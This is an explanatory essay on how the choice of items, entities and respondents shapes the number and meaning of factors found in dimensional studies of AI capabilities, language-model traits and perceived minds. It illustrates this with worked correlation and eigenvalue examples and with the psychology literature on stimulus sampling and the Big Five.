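# How the choice of stimuli shapes conclusions from dimensional studies of AI behavior

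## Factor analysis and the choices behind it

Factor analysis is a statistical method for describing many measurements with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence, and personality researchers later used it to arrive at the "Big Five" traits. Researchers now apply it to the capabilities of AI models, to their personality-like traits, and to the minds that people perceive in machines.

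The studies disagree on how many dimensions there are. For the capabilities of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight. For how people perceive minds, *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found one, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found two, and *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) found three. Some of this disagreement comes from the statistics and some from what the researchers put into their tables, and telling the two apart takes a little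 algebra.

### What goes into the table

A factor analysis starts from a table of numbers. Each column is an *item*, something the researcher measures, such as a test or a questionnaire statement. A study's full set of items is its *battery*. Each row is usually an *entity*, something the researcher tests or rates, such as an AI model, a robot or a dog. The items and entities together are the study's *stimuli*.

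Studies of capabilities use a table with AI models as rows and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as columns. Maimon and colleagues filled such a table with the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Studies of traits vary more. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models, so each row is a model and each column is a questionnaire score. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, also used models as rows, but their columns are measures of behavior averaged over recorded runs, such as how often one kind of action follows another or what share of a model's words express emotion. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), one model answers questionnaires as 272 different people, with each person's answers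 to another questionnaire in its prompt, and each row is one of these personas. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) also uses personas as rows. Correlations in such a table describe how one model's answers shift with the persona, not how models differ from each other.

Studies of perceived minds add *respondents*, the people who give the ratings. Gray and colleagues used 13 characters, including an infant, a frog, God and a sociable robot named Kismet, and 18 mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain. Each respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one capacity. Averaging over respondents left a table with characters as rows and capacities as columns.

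### From scores to factors

Suppose eight models take four tests, with these (invented) scores out of 100:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Reading | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| E | 60 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| F | 50 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| G | 40 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| H | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 to 1. To get it, subtract each column's mean (60 in every case here), multiply the two deviations in each row, add up the products, and divide by the figure that two identical columns with this spread would give. For algebra and geometry the products sum to 2,400 and the divisor is 2,800, so the correlation is 0.86. For algebra and reading it is 1,000 over 2,800, or 0.36. Doing this for every pair yields the correlation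 matrix:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Reading | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Geometry | 0.86 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Reading | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Summaries | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 1 |

From here on the analysis uses only this matrix. Every entry is positive, a pattern psychologists call a *positive manifold*.

The factor model explains the correlations by unobserved causes. In the notation of Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, it reads

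$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ holds one model's scores on all the items (here in standard deviations from the mean), $f$ its standing on the factors, $L$ the *loadings*, which give the strength of the relation between each item and each factor, and $e$ whatever is peculiar to a single item, including plain measurement error. If the factors are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, summed over the factors.

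That rule makes the model testable. With a single factor, the algebra–geometry correlation times the reading–summaries correlation would equal the algebra–reading correlation times the geometry–summaries correlation, because each would equal the product of all four loadings. In the example the two products are 0.73 and 0.13, so one factor cannot have produced this matrix. Two factors can, if every test loads 0.78 on a general factor and the second factor has loadings of 0.50 for the mathematics tests and −0.50 for the language tests. The correlations are then $0.78^2 + 0.50^2 = 0.86$ within each pair of similar tests and $0.78^2 - 0.50^2 = 0.36$ across pairs, as required. The 0.86 is also each test's *communality*, the share of its variance that the factors explain. The remaining 0.14 is specific to that test.

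Principal components are closely related to factors. A principal component is a weighted sum of the items, with weights chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible, and its *eigenvalue* is the amount it captures. Each standardized item has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of items. *A Quick Primer on Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Newsom, 2025) gives the example of a 12-item scale whose largest eigenvalue is 3, so that component accounts for 3/12, or 25%, of the variance. In the four-test example, the eigenvalues are 2.57, 1.14, 0.14 and 0.14. The first component, an equally weighted sum of all four tests, accounts for 64% of the variance. The second, mathematics minus language, accounts for 29%.

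Components and factors give similar results here (the general loading is 0.80 for the component and 0.78 for the factor), but they rest on different assumptions. Kearns shows that principal components are the factor model with $e$ set to zero. If one benchmark has an odd answer format that lowers some models' scores, the factor model can assign that variance to the benchmark itself, whereas a component has to include it. Maimon and colleagues chose factors for this reason, since a single erratic benchmark with a large variance can dominate a component. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015) complain in *Risky Business* that many applied researchers confuse the two methods.

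Loadings also have no unique solution. *Rotation* turns the factors to new positions without changing the correlations they imply, usually so that each item loads heavily on one factor and lightly on the rest. All three solutions below reproduce the example matrix exactly:

| Solution | Algebra and geometry load | Reading and summaries load |
|---|---|---|
| Unrotated: general factor, contrast factor | 0.78, 0.50 | 0.78, −0.50 |
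| Orthogonal rotation: mathematics factor, language factor | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.90 |
| Oblique rotation: the same two, correlated at 0.42 | 0.93, 0 | 0, 0.93 |

Orthogonal rotations, most often varimax, keep the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotations, such as oblimin, allow them to correlate. The same eight models can therefore be described as having either a general ability plus a leaning towards mathematics or language, or two separate skills that tend to go together, and we can't use the scores to choose between these descriptions. Newsom notes that software defaults to orthogonal rotation, although uncorrelated factors are rarely a sensible assumption in the social sciences. Gray and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used varimax, while Burnell and colleagues used oblimin.

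### How many factors to keep

A matrix of 44 items has 44 eigenvalues, and the analyst needs a *retention rule* to decide how many factors to keep. The most common is the Kaiser rule, which keeps those with eigenvalues above 1, on the grounds that a component with a smaller eigenvalue carries less variance than a single item. In the four-test example, the rule gives two factors.

Parallel analysis is stricter. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a real eigenvalue only if it exceeds the average (or, in a stricter version, the 95th percentile) of the random eigenvalues in the same position. Small tables produce sizeable correlations by chance. Two random columns of eight numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.38, positive or negative, which is larger than the 0.36 between mathematics and language above.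 A second eigenvalue of 1.14 is unremarkable in random data of that size, and the stricter version of parallel analysis would discard it.

van der Eijk and Rose measured how often such rules go wrong. They simulated 2,400 sets of answers to five-point survey questions, every set with exactly one underlying dimension. The Kaiser rule was very prone to finding more. Parallel analysis did better, though it still over-counted under quite ordinary conditions, particularly with more than eight items. The risk grew with the number of items, so a longer battery can show more factors than a shorter one even when the extra items bring in nothing new. Benchmark scores are not five-point answers, and the error rates need not carry over, but the dependence of the Kaiser rule on battery length is built into the arithmetic: more items mean a larger total for the eigenvalues to share, against a threshold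 that stays at 1.

The studies that reached different counts also differed in how they decided the number of factors to keep. Gray and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues over 1. Maimon and colleagues combined that rule with a target of explaining 85% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which balances fit against the number of factors. Tzelios and colleagues applied nine rules to 500 resampled versions of each dataset and used the majority result. Some of the gap between three capabilities and eight may therefore come from the retention rule as well as the choice of benchmarks.

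Everything so far is *exploratory* analysis, in which any item may load on any factor. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the researcher states beforehand how many factors there are and which items belong to which, fixes the other loadings at zero, and checks how well the correlations implied by this model match the observed ones. For the four tests, that could mean a mathematics factor and a language factor with no cross-loadings, as in the oblique solution above. Specifying the structure in advance guards against making up an interpretation to fit whatever loadings turn up. But Tzelios and colleagues point out that a researcher who tests only a multi-dimensional structure may confirm it even when a single dimension would describe the data better.

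The factor model draws straight lines, which suits test totals better than single questions with right or wrong answers. For these, psychologists use *item response theory*, where the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve. Kearns gives the version for multiple-choice questions:

$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability of the model taking the test, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the question, $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the curve, which plays much the same role as a factor loading. With five answer options, $c$ is 0.2, and a model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty answers correctly 60% of the time. Multidimensional versions replace $\theta$ with several abilities, and the analyst has to decide how many, as in factor analysis.

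### The choices that come first

Newsom lists three decisions in an exploratory analysis, all made after the table exists: the number of factors, the method of extracting them and the rotation. East Carolina University's *Review of Article on Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis*, a summary of a 1999 methods paper, begins one step earlier, with the selection of items. Studies of AI involve at least four earlier choices.

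- Which items. Burnell and colleagues had 34 tasks available and analyzed 27, leaving out tasks with many missing scores, tasks without a clear cognitive basis and near-duplicates. Zhao and colleagues computed 318 features of behavior and kept the 79 that were stable within tasks, consistent across them and different enough between models.
- Which entities. Tzelios and colleagues had people rate 40 or more, split about evenly between humans, other animals and everything else. Gray and colleagues had 13, and a table with 13 rows can have at most 12 eigenvalues above zero, however many capacities are in its columns.
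- Which respondents. Gray and colleagues recruited visitors to a website, Tzelios and colleagues psychology students. When a language model fills in the questionnaire, the model is the respondent, and the prompt settles whom it answers as. Plisiecki and colleagues tried three framings: no stated identity, a typical human, and the model itself reporting on functional analogues of human experience.
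- Over which of these to compute the correlations.

The last choice is how to reduce the data to the flat table that factor analysis needs. Ratings form a box whose three sides are items, entities and respondents. The idea comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell's "data box" of persons, variables and occasions, which Nesselroade and Molenaar (2022) describe in *On Standardized Measurement in Behavioral Science*. The researcher has to average over one side or cut a slice, and different cuts can give different factors. *Applying P-Technique Factor Analysis to Explore Person-Specific Models of Readiness-to-Exercise* cites several personality studies in which the structure of one person's answers over time differed from the structure across many people. The researcher can also correlate the table's rows instead of its columns. *Analysis of eHealth Search Perspectives Among Female College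 Students* did this with students' rankings of 36 statements, and its factors are groups of like-minded students.

Two capacities can correlate negatively across raters and positively across the entities they rate, as a made-up example shows. Three people rate a robot's capacity to feel pain at 1, 2 and 3, and its capacity to plan at 5, 4 and 3. Across these people, the two capacities correlate at −1. The robot's average ratings are 2 for pain and 4 for planning, while a rock averages 1 and 1, a dog 6 and 4, and an adult human 7 and 7. Across these four entities, the two capacities correlate at 0.83. Gray and colleagues correlated across entities, so their factors describe how characters differ in respondents' average ratings. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* had participants rate a single robot on capacities from the same list, so its factors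 describe how people differ in the capacities they attribute to that robot.

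## Why conclusions reach only as far as the stimuli sampled

Experimental psychologists argued about the choice of stimuli long before anyone factor-analyzed a language model. Their arguments are an easier place to start because they mostly concern the difference between two averages, which is simpler than a correlation matrix.

In the 1940s, the perception researcher Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations at all. He proposed *representative design*, in which researchers draw situations from the environment their conclusions are about. In one study of how well people judge size, an experimenter followed a student through her ordinary day, stopped her at irregular moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

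The argument took a statistical form in research on language. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) traces it to a 1964 paper by Edmund Coleman and to Herbert Clark's more influential 1973 critique of the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". An effect is *fixed* if the researcher cares only about the levels in the study, and *random* if those levels stand in for a larger population. Psychologists treated their participants as random but their words as fixed, even though they drew conclusions about words in general.

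In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) compare two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second, but the usual analysis supports only a claim about those six words. In a random selection of 100 brain-imaging experiments, Westfall and colleagues found 63 that used several stimuli and clearly needed to generalize beyond them. They knew of no such experiment whose analysis treated both participants and stimuli as random effects.

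### One stimulus for a whole category

Most of these writers warned that a result might not hold for other words. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), argue that using too few stimuli can also undermine *construct validity*, which is whether the experiment varied what the researcher says it varied. If one man and one woman each give the same speech and the man persuades more people, the cause could be gender or any other difference between the two speakers. On this view, the experiment has a sample size of one, regardless of how many people listened.

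To study how credible child witnesses seem, researchers filmed a child or an adult giving scripted testimony and asked mock jurors how credible the witness was. Some studies found children less credible than adults, some found no difference, and some found six- to eight-year-olds more credible. Each study used only one or occasionally two witnesses per age group, so it compared particular children with particular adults rather than children with adults in general. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven jurors rate each. Credibility ratings varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

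Adding a second child and a second adult would have helped less than one might expect. If the age groups do not differ in credibility, the two children and two adults can rank in six equally likely orders by age group, and in two of these both witnesses from one group outrank both from the other. This leaves a one-in-three chance of a clean but false age difference, which will be statistically significant with enough jurors. A real difference can also appear reversed, which Wells and Windschitl call *diametrical error*. They calculate that if two groups' credibility scores overlap by about half, picking one witness from each gives the wrong direction 10.7% of the time. At 71% overlap, the figure is nearly 23%. Adding jurors makes this worse because it makes the reversed difference statistically significant.

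Psychologists often fail to notice when a study uses too few stimuli. Wells and Windschitl emailed students and faculty a description of a fictional study, in which one man and one woman asked roughly 1,000 strangers for directions, and invited them to list its flaws. Fewer than 15% of the faculty mentioned that the study needed more men and women when the description called the pair "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", compared with 63% when it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Replacing category labels with individual names is also useful for studies of perceived minds. Gray and colleagues' 13 characters included only one robot, Kismet, so their findings about robots are strictly findings about Kismet.

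### The error that more participants leave in place

Suppose an experiment compares two conditions with $q$ different stimuli in each, and that the stimuli within a condition have true averages that differ from one another with a standard deviation of $s$. The mean of $q$ randomly drawn stimuli then has a variance of $s^2/q$ around the true mean of its category. The difference between two such means has twice that variance, and the participants add some of their own:

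$$\text{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{2s^2}{q} + V_n$$

The last term, $V_n$, shrinks towards zero as the number of participants, $n$, grows, but the term before it does not depend on $n$. With $s = 0.5$ and $q = 4$, that term is $2 \times 0.25 / 4 = 0.125$, so the standard error (the square root of the variance) is at least 0.35, even with a million participants. Halving that minimum takes four times as many stimuli.

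The usual analysis averages over the stimuli and counts only $V_n$. Say that this gives a standard error of 0.1. The analyst then declares any difference larger than 0.196 significant, and expects to be wrong 5% of the time when there is no true difference. With $s = 0.5$ the actual rates are these:

| Stimuli per condition | Standard error from the stimuli alone | False positives |
|---|---|---|
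| 1 | 0.71 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 17% |

Quadrupling the number of participants halves the standard error from sampling participants, from 0.1 to 0.05. With four stimuli, this raises the false-positive rate from 59% to 78%, because the analyst becomes more confident about a difference that comes from the stimuli.

Simulations give similar figures. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases the usual tests had error rates at least ten times the intended rate. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed substantial biases in social psychologists' usual analyses ("factor" here means a variable in the design, not an unobserved dimension). Westfall and colleagues cite that paper and other research as evidence that false-positive rates often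 exceed 50% under realistic conditions. *Power and Type-1 Error Trade-Off in ANOVA versus Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, a thesis, found rates of up to 58% in simulations modeled on a real dataset.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny proposed using a *mixed model*, which estimates the variation among participants and among stimuli together and includes both in the standard error. This corrects the test, but it cannot supply stimuli that the researcher never used. In a later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) show how this limits *power*, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Power approaches 100% as the sample grows when there is a single random variable, but levels off earlier when the set of stimuli is fixed. By their formula, if stimuli account for 30% of the variance, power to detect a medium-sized effect never rises above about 20%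 with four stimuli per condition, or about 70% with 16. They also cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli. When the two kinds of variance are about equal, it is usually better to enlarge the smaller sample.

Researchers can use more stimuli without asking each participant more questions by giving different participants different stimuli. If 30 people answer 15 questions each, this allows 450 stimuli instead of the 15 in a shared set. Researchers can also make their stimuli more alike, for instance by editing facial hair out of photographs. This lowers $s$, but the conclusion then applies only to faces without facial hair.

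Repeating a study with its original stimuli tests less than it seems to. In *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) argue that a replication should use new stimuli for the same reason that it recruits new people, and that it often needs more stimuli than the original study had. Their example is the "risky shift", the finding that groups make riskier choices than individuals do. Nearly all studies of it used the same set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative, so each new study repeated the set's peculiarities.

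Tal Yarkoni extended the complaint in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), arguing that psychologists state broad hypotheses but test them with statistical models that leave out variation in stimuli, tasks, experimenters and research sites. One of his examples is verbal overshadowing, in which people who describe a face become worse at recognizing it. More than 2,000 people took part in a coordinated replication across many laboratories, but all of them watched the same video of one robber, so even a very precise estimate of the effect for that video is weak evidence about other faces.

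### Stimuli that nobody drew at random

The formula $2s^2/q$ assumes that stimuli are drawn at random from a population, but researchers rarely choose them that way. They think of some, discard any that seem unsuitable, and stop when they have enough. In a reply to Yarkoni, Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips argued that random effects are inappropriate for many common designs because the variation among stimuli chosen this way is systematic.

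Wells and Windschitl are less strict. They say that stimuli need not be randomly sampled to be treated as random in the analysis, and they point out, following David Kenny, that experimenters rarely sample their participants randomly either. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it does not establish which population the result describes. If the chosen stimuli exaggerate a difference by 0.3 on average, the expected squared error is $0.3^2 + 2s^2/q$ before counting error from the participants, and choosing more stimuli in the same way reduces only the second term. Hand-picking can also make Clark's correction too strict. Psycholinguists who answered Clark observed that experimenters often match the words in their two conditions for properties such as length and frequency, which removes much of the variation that the correction allows for. A random-effects model is a reasonable default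 for hand-picked stimuli, but its standard error is accurate only to the extent that the researcher's choices resemble a random draw.

*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) describes the way researchers currently choose stimuli as unsystematic, undocumented and impossible to reproduce. It proposes Mix-and-Match, a form of stratified sampling in which the researcher divides the possible stimuli into groups and samples within each, following steps that someone else could repeat. The aim differs from Clark's. Simonsohn argues that researchers should worry less about whether unchosen stimuli would show the same average effect, and more about whether the chosen ones produce the effect for the hypothesized reason.

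For that purpose they plot the result for every stimulus next to the spread that chance alone would produce. One reanalysis covers an experiment with 20 pairs of stories about whether it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing. The published averages differed clearly between intentional and unintentional acts, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant difference individually. The largest difference came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables, and readers may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him. In another experiment, students chose partners from photographs, and the original conclusion was that an expansive pose made no difference for Black partners (the averages were 23% and 22%). Yet about half the individual partners showed a significant effect, and one was chosen by 47% of students in one pose and 13%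 in the other. The average hid these large effects because they went in opposite directions.

Simonsohn says five to ten stimuli can be plenty with this approach. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting smaller effects may take more than 100. These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because a few well-chosen stimuli can expose a faulty explanation, while estimating how much a whole population of stimuli varies takes a large sample. A claim about how many dimensions a domain has is closer to the second task, since it depends on how everything in the domain varies together.

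### From averages to correlations

In all these experiments, the researcher is estimating something that exists apart from the stimuli. For example, nouns and verbs differ by some average amount, and a small sample of words gives a poor estimate of it. In a factor analysis, the stimuli can add noise, but they also determine the correlation matrix itself. The items define its rows and columns, and each correlation is calculated from data on the entities.

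The earlier example, with four tests and eight models, shows both effects. If the battery had contained only algebra and geometry, the only correlation would have been the 0.86 between them, and adding more models could not have revealed the contrast between mathematics and language. If the battery stays the same but the four weaker models (E to H) are removed, the correlation between algebra and reading falls from 0.36 to −0.80, so the positive manifold disappears even though the remaining scores are unchanged.

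Like adding participants in the experiments, adding respondents makes each average rating more precise, and so makes the correlations across the study's stimuli more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other stimuli. If Gray and colleagues had drawn their 13 characters at random from a large population of characters, a correlation of 0.5 between two mental capacities across the 13 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.82, even with perfectly measured averages.

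Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has its own account of stimulus sampling. In the *domain sampling* model, the items of a test are a random sample from a large domain of items that the researcher could have used, and the score of interest is the one a person would get on the whole domain. Lee Cronbach showed in 1951 that his coefficient alpha can be read in this way, as the correlation to expect between two tests whose items come from the same pool. For $k$ standardized items with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is

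$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

The six correlations among the four tests average 0.52, which gives an alpha of 0.81. Another four tests from the same domain should therefore rank the models in a similar order by total score. With eight tests, alpha would be 0.90.

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, extends this to several kinds of sampling at once. Instead of one lump of measurement error, it estimates a separate variance for each source. When respondents rate entities on a set of items, the error in an entity's average score, relative to the other entities, is

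$$\frac{\sigma^2_{ei}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{er}}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{eir}}{n_i n_r},$$

where $n_i$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of items and respondents. The numerators measure how far the differences between entities depend on the item, on the respondent, and on the combination of the two (together with leftover noise). Dividing the true variance between entities by that variance plus this error gives a coefficient between 0 and 1.

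Suppose the true variance is 1 and the numerators of the error terms are 2 for items, 1 for respondents and 4 for the two combined. With four items and 100 respondents, the coefficient is 0.66. Increasing the respondents to 10,000 raises it only to 0.67, while using 16 items with the original 100 respondents raises it to 0.88. Adding respondents can't remove the error that comes from having few items, just as in the experiments it couldn't remove the error from having few words or witnesses. The same method applies to leaderboards of AI models, where the benchmarks are the items.

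Both tools measure how well a *total score* generalizes, not how many dimensions underlie it. The four tests have an alpha of 0.81 even though a single factor cannot reproduce their correlations. In generalizability theory, differences such as some models being better at mathematics and others at language are part of $\sigma^2_{ei}$, the dependence on the item, which the formula treats as error to average away. A factor analyst looks for structure in that same variance. A battery can therefore rank entities reliably and still be poor evidence of how many dimensions they differ on.

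Domain sampling also requires defining the domain. The psycholinguists Clark discussed could, in principle, draw nouns from a dictionary, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model could do or every mental capacity a person might see in a robot. Where researchers draw the boundary affects the result. In the four-test example, a new sample of tests can contain a third cluster only if the domain includes programming.

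## How the choice of items creates, merges and splits factors

Suppose people have two abilities, verbal and spatial, and so many people are tested that there is no sampling error. Any two verbal items correlate at 0.6, as do any two spatial items, while a verbal item and a spatial item correlate at 0.3. The factor model gives these correlations if every item loads 0.775 on its own ability and the two abilities correlate at 0.5, because 0.775 × 0.775 is about 0.6 and half of that is 0.3.

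Suppose a battery has three verbal and three spatial items, with correlations of 0.6 between items of the same kind and 0.3 between items of different kinds. Its eigenvalues are 3.1, 1.3 and four of 0.4. The largest belongs to the sum of all six items. It adds an item's own variance to its correlations with the two other items of its kind and the three of the other kind, which gives 1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.1. The second belongs to the contrast between verbal and spatial items, which subtracts the last term and gives 1 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. The Kaiser rule keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, so it keeps two here.

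Replacing two of the spatial items with verbal ones gives a battery of five verbal items and one spatial item. The eigenvalues become 3.58, 0.83 and four of 0.4, and the Kaiser rule keeps one factor, even though the abilities and their correlation have not changed.

### Why a factor needs several items

For $p$ verbal and $q$ spatial items, the two eigenvalues that matter are

$$\lambda = 0.4 + 0.3\left(p + q \pm \sqrt{p^2 - pq + q^2}\right).$$

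With a single spatial item, the smaller of the two eigenvalues rises towards 0.85 as verbal items are added, but never reaches 1. With two spatial items and four verbal ones, it is 1.16, so the second factor reappears.

One factor reproduces this matrix perfectly, so a better retention rule would not recover a separate spatial factor from the single spatial item. The verbal items load 0.775 on the one factor and the spatial item loads 0.387, and 0.775 × 0.387 is 0.3, the correlation between a verbal item and the spatial item. The model places spatial ability in $e$, the part specific to one item. All six loadings are positive, so a researcher could reasonably report a general factor, but this factor is verbal ability. Only a second spatial item could reveal the mistake, because it would correlate at 0.6 with the first, while the one-factor model predicts 0.15.

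### Copies and narrow skills

A researcher can easily get more spatial items by varying the existing one. Suppose it is a paper-folding puzzle, and the researcher adds two versions with slightly different folds. The three versions correlate at 0.9 with each other and still at 0.3 with the five verbal items. The eigenvalues are now 4.3 and 1.9, with the rest at 0.4 or below, so there is a second factor. Three distinct spatial items would have given a second eigenvalue of only 1.49, so the near-copies make the evidence for a spatial factor look stronger than distinct items would.

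Of the 0.9 that the copies share, 0.6 comes from spatial ability and 0.3 from this particular puzzle. But the correlations among the copies would be exactly the same if the puzzle measured only skill at folding paper and no wider spatial ability. Cattell called this kind of factor a "bloated specific", meaning that repetition has inflated variance belonging to one item into a factor. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, is 0.96 for the three copies and 0.82 for three different spatial items, so a researcher who picks items to raise alpha will tend to choose copies.

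Adding items can also split an ability. Suppose verbal ability includes narrower skills, such as vocabulary and grammar. Two items on the same skill correlate at 0.8, and items on different verbal skills at 0.6, as before. With $k$ vocabulary items and $k$ grammar items, the contrast between the two skills has an eigenvalue of

$$1 + 0.8(k-1) - 0.6k = 0.2 + 0.2k.$$

With one vocabulary item and one grammar item, the second eigenvalue is 0.4, which looks like noise specific to the items. With five of each, it is 1.2, which is above the Kaiser rule's cutoff of 1, so the rule counts vocabulary and grammar as separate factors.

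| Battery | Largest eigenvalues | Factors kept by the Kaiser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 verbal, 3 spatial | 3.10, 1.30, 0.40 | 2 |
| 5 verbal, 1 spatial | 3.58, 0.83, 0.40 | 1 |
| 5 verbal, 3 versions of one spatial item | 4.30, 1.90, 0.40 | 2 |
| 5 vocabulary, 5 grammar, 3 spatial | 7.69, 1.71, 1.20, 0.40 | 3 |

The last two batteries are more alike than their descriptions suggest, because in both, some items correlate more highly than their broad ability explains. The correlation matrix alone can't show whether the extra factor is a useful narrow skill or a bloated specific. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as whether the factor predicts anything beyond the test or reappears when someone else writes the items.

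### The words behind the Big Five

Personality psychologists, unlike most researchers, can sample their items from an existing list, the dictionary. Saucier (1997) points out in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* that the number of possible questionnaire statements is practically infinite, while a language has a finite number of common words for describing people. The *lexical approach* starts from those words, on the assumption that people have coined words for the traits they care about most. However, researchers have differed on which words describe personality.

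The Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and a disputed fifth) first emerged from 35 rating scales that Cattell assembled in the 1940s. *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (Peabody and Goldberg, 1989) compared those results with results from a more representative set of 57 scales. Peabody had built this set by sorting 571 trait terms into groups of similar meaning and choosing pairs of opposites, such as warm–cold, to represent the groups (*Selecting Representative Trait Adjectives*, Peabody, 1987).

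Cattell's set has six scales on emotional stability and two on conscientiousness, while the set of 57 has four on emotional stability and twelve on conscientiousness. In ratings that covered both liked and disliked people, each factor accounted for more of the variance in the set that had more scales on it. Emotional stability accounted for 12% with Cattell's scales and 4% with the 57, and conscientiousness accounted for 8% with Cattell's and 14% with the 57. The studies with Cattell's scales also averaged over several raters, which probably raised their percentages in general, but that cannot explain why emotional stability was larger with Cattell's scales and conscientiousness was smaller.

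The name of the disputed fifth factor has depended on the choice of items. Cattell replaced ratings of intelligence with an intelligence test, and later researchers dropped the test. This left scales such as cultured–boorish, so they called the factor Culture. When other researchers put words for intelligence back in, the factor was about intellect, and the culture words mostly grouped with conscientiousness. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, whose scales covered the imaginative side of intelligence better than the analytical side, called the factor Openness to Experience. Peabody and Goldberg argue that this name fits only if the two sides form separate factors, which they did in two of 16 relevant datasets.

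The choice of items can also make a factor structure harder to challenge later. In 1963 Warren Norman cut Cattell's 35 scales to 20 by keeping the four that belonged most clearly to each factor, and many later studies used those 20. Because Norman had removed the scales that fell between factors, these studies had little chance of finding different factors.

Saucier tested the effect of word choice directly. Nearly 200 people rated their familiarity with over 3,300 adjectives, and Saucier kept the 500 most familiar. Fifteen judges then sorted these into dispositions (such as "stubborn"), temporary states ("anxious"), social evaluations ("admirable") and physical appearance ("skinny"). 700 adults rated themselves on every word, and 201 people rated an acquaintance. Saucier analyzed four selections of these words using the same ratings, so any difference between the results had to come from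 the choice of words.

To decide how many factors to keep, Saucier measured how well the factors from one random half of the words matched those from the other half, and how well self-ratings matched ratings of acquaintances. With 239 words for dispositions and states, the average agreement was 0.72 for five factors and 0.65 for six. The five factors were the Big Five. With all 500 words, agreement was 0.72 for seven factors and 0.63 for eight. The two extra factors were attractiveness and a factor of insults such as "evil" and "good-for-nothing". These margins are small (five factors from all 500 words scored 0.68), and parallel analysis suggested as many as 30 factors, so the case for exactly five or seven depends partly on Saucier's criterion.

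Another kind of artifact may arise when items group together because people's answers to them have a similar distribution, even if their meanings have little in common. Besides insults, the insult factor included "homeless" and "blind". Hardly anyone applies the factor's words to themselves, so nearly all the answers are at the bottom of the scale. The 20 words with the most lopsided answers all loaded at least 0.30 on this factor. The factor disappeared from the self-ratings when Saucier left out the adjustment for how each person uses the rating scale.

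Better coverage can also break up a factor. Earlier researchers who sampled words more widely had found a factor of praise, with words such as "outstanding" and "impressive". Saucier's set contained 14 of these words, but nine loaded mainly on intellect and five on attractiveness. Some of the earlier sets apparently had too few words for intellect and attractiveness for this split to appear.

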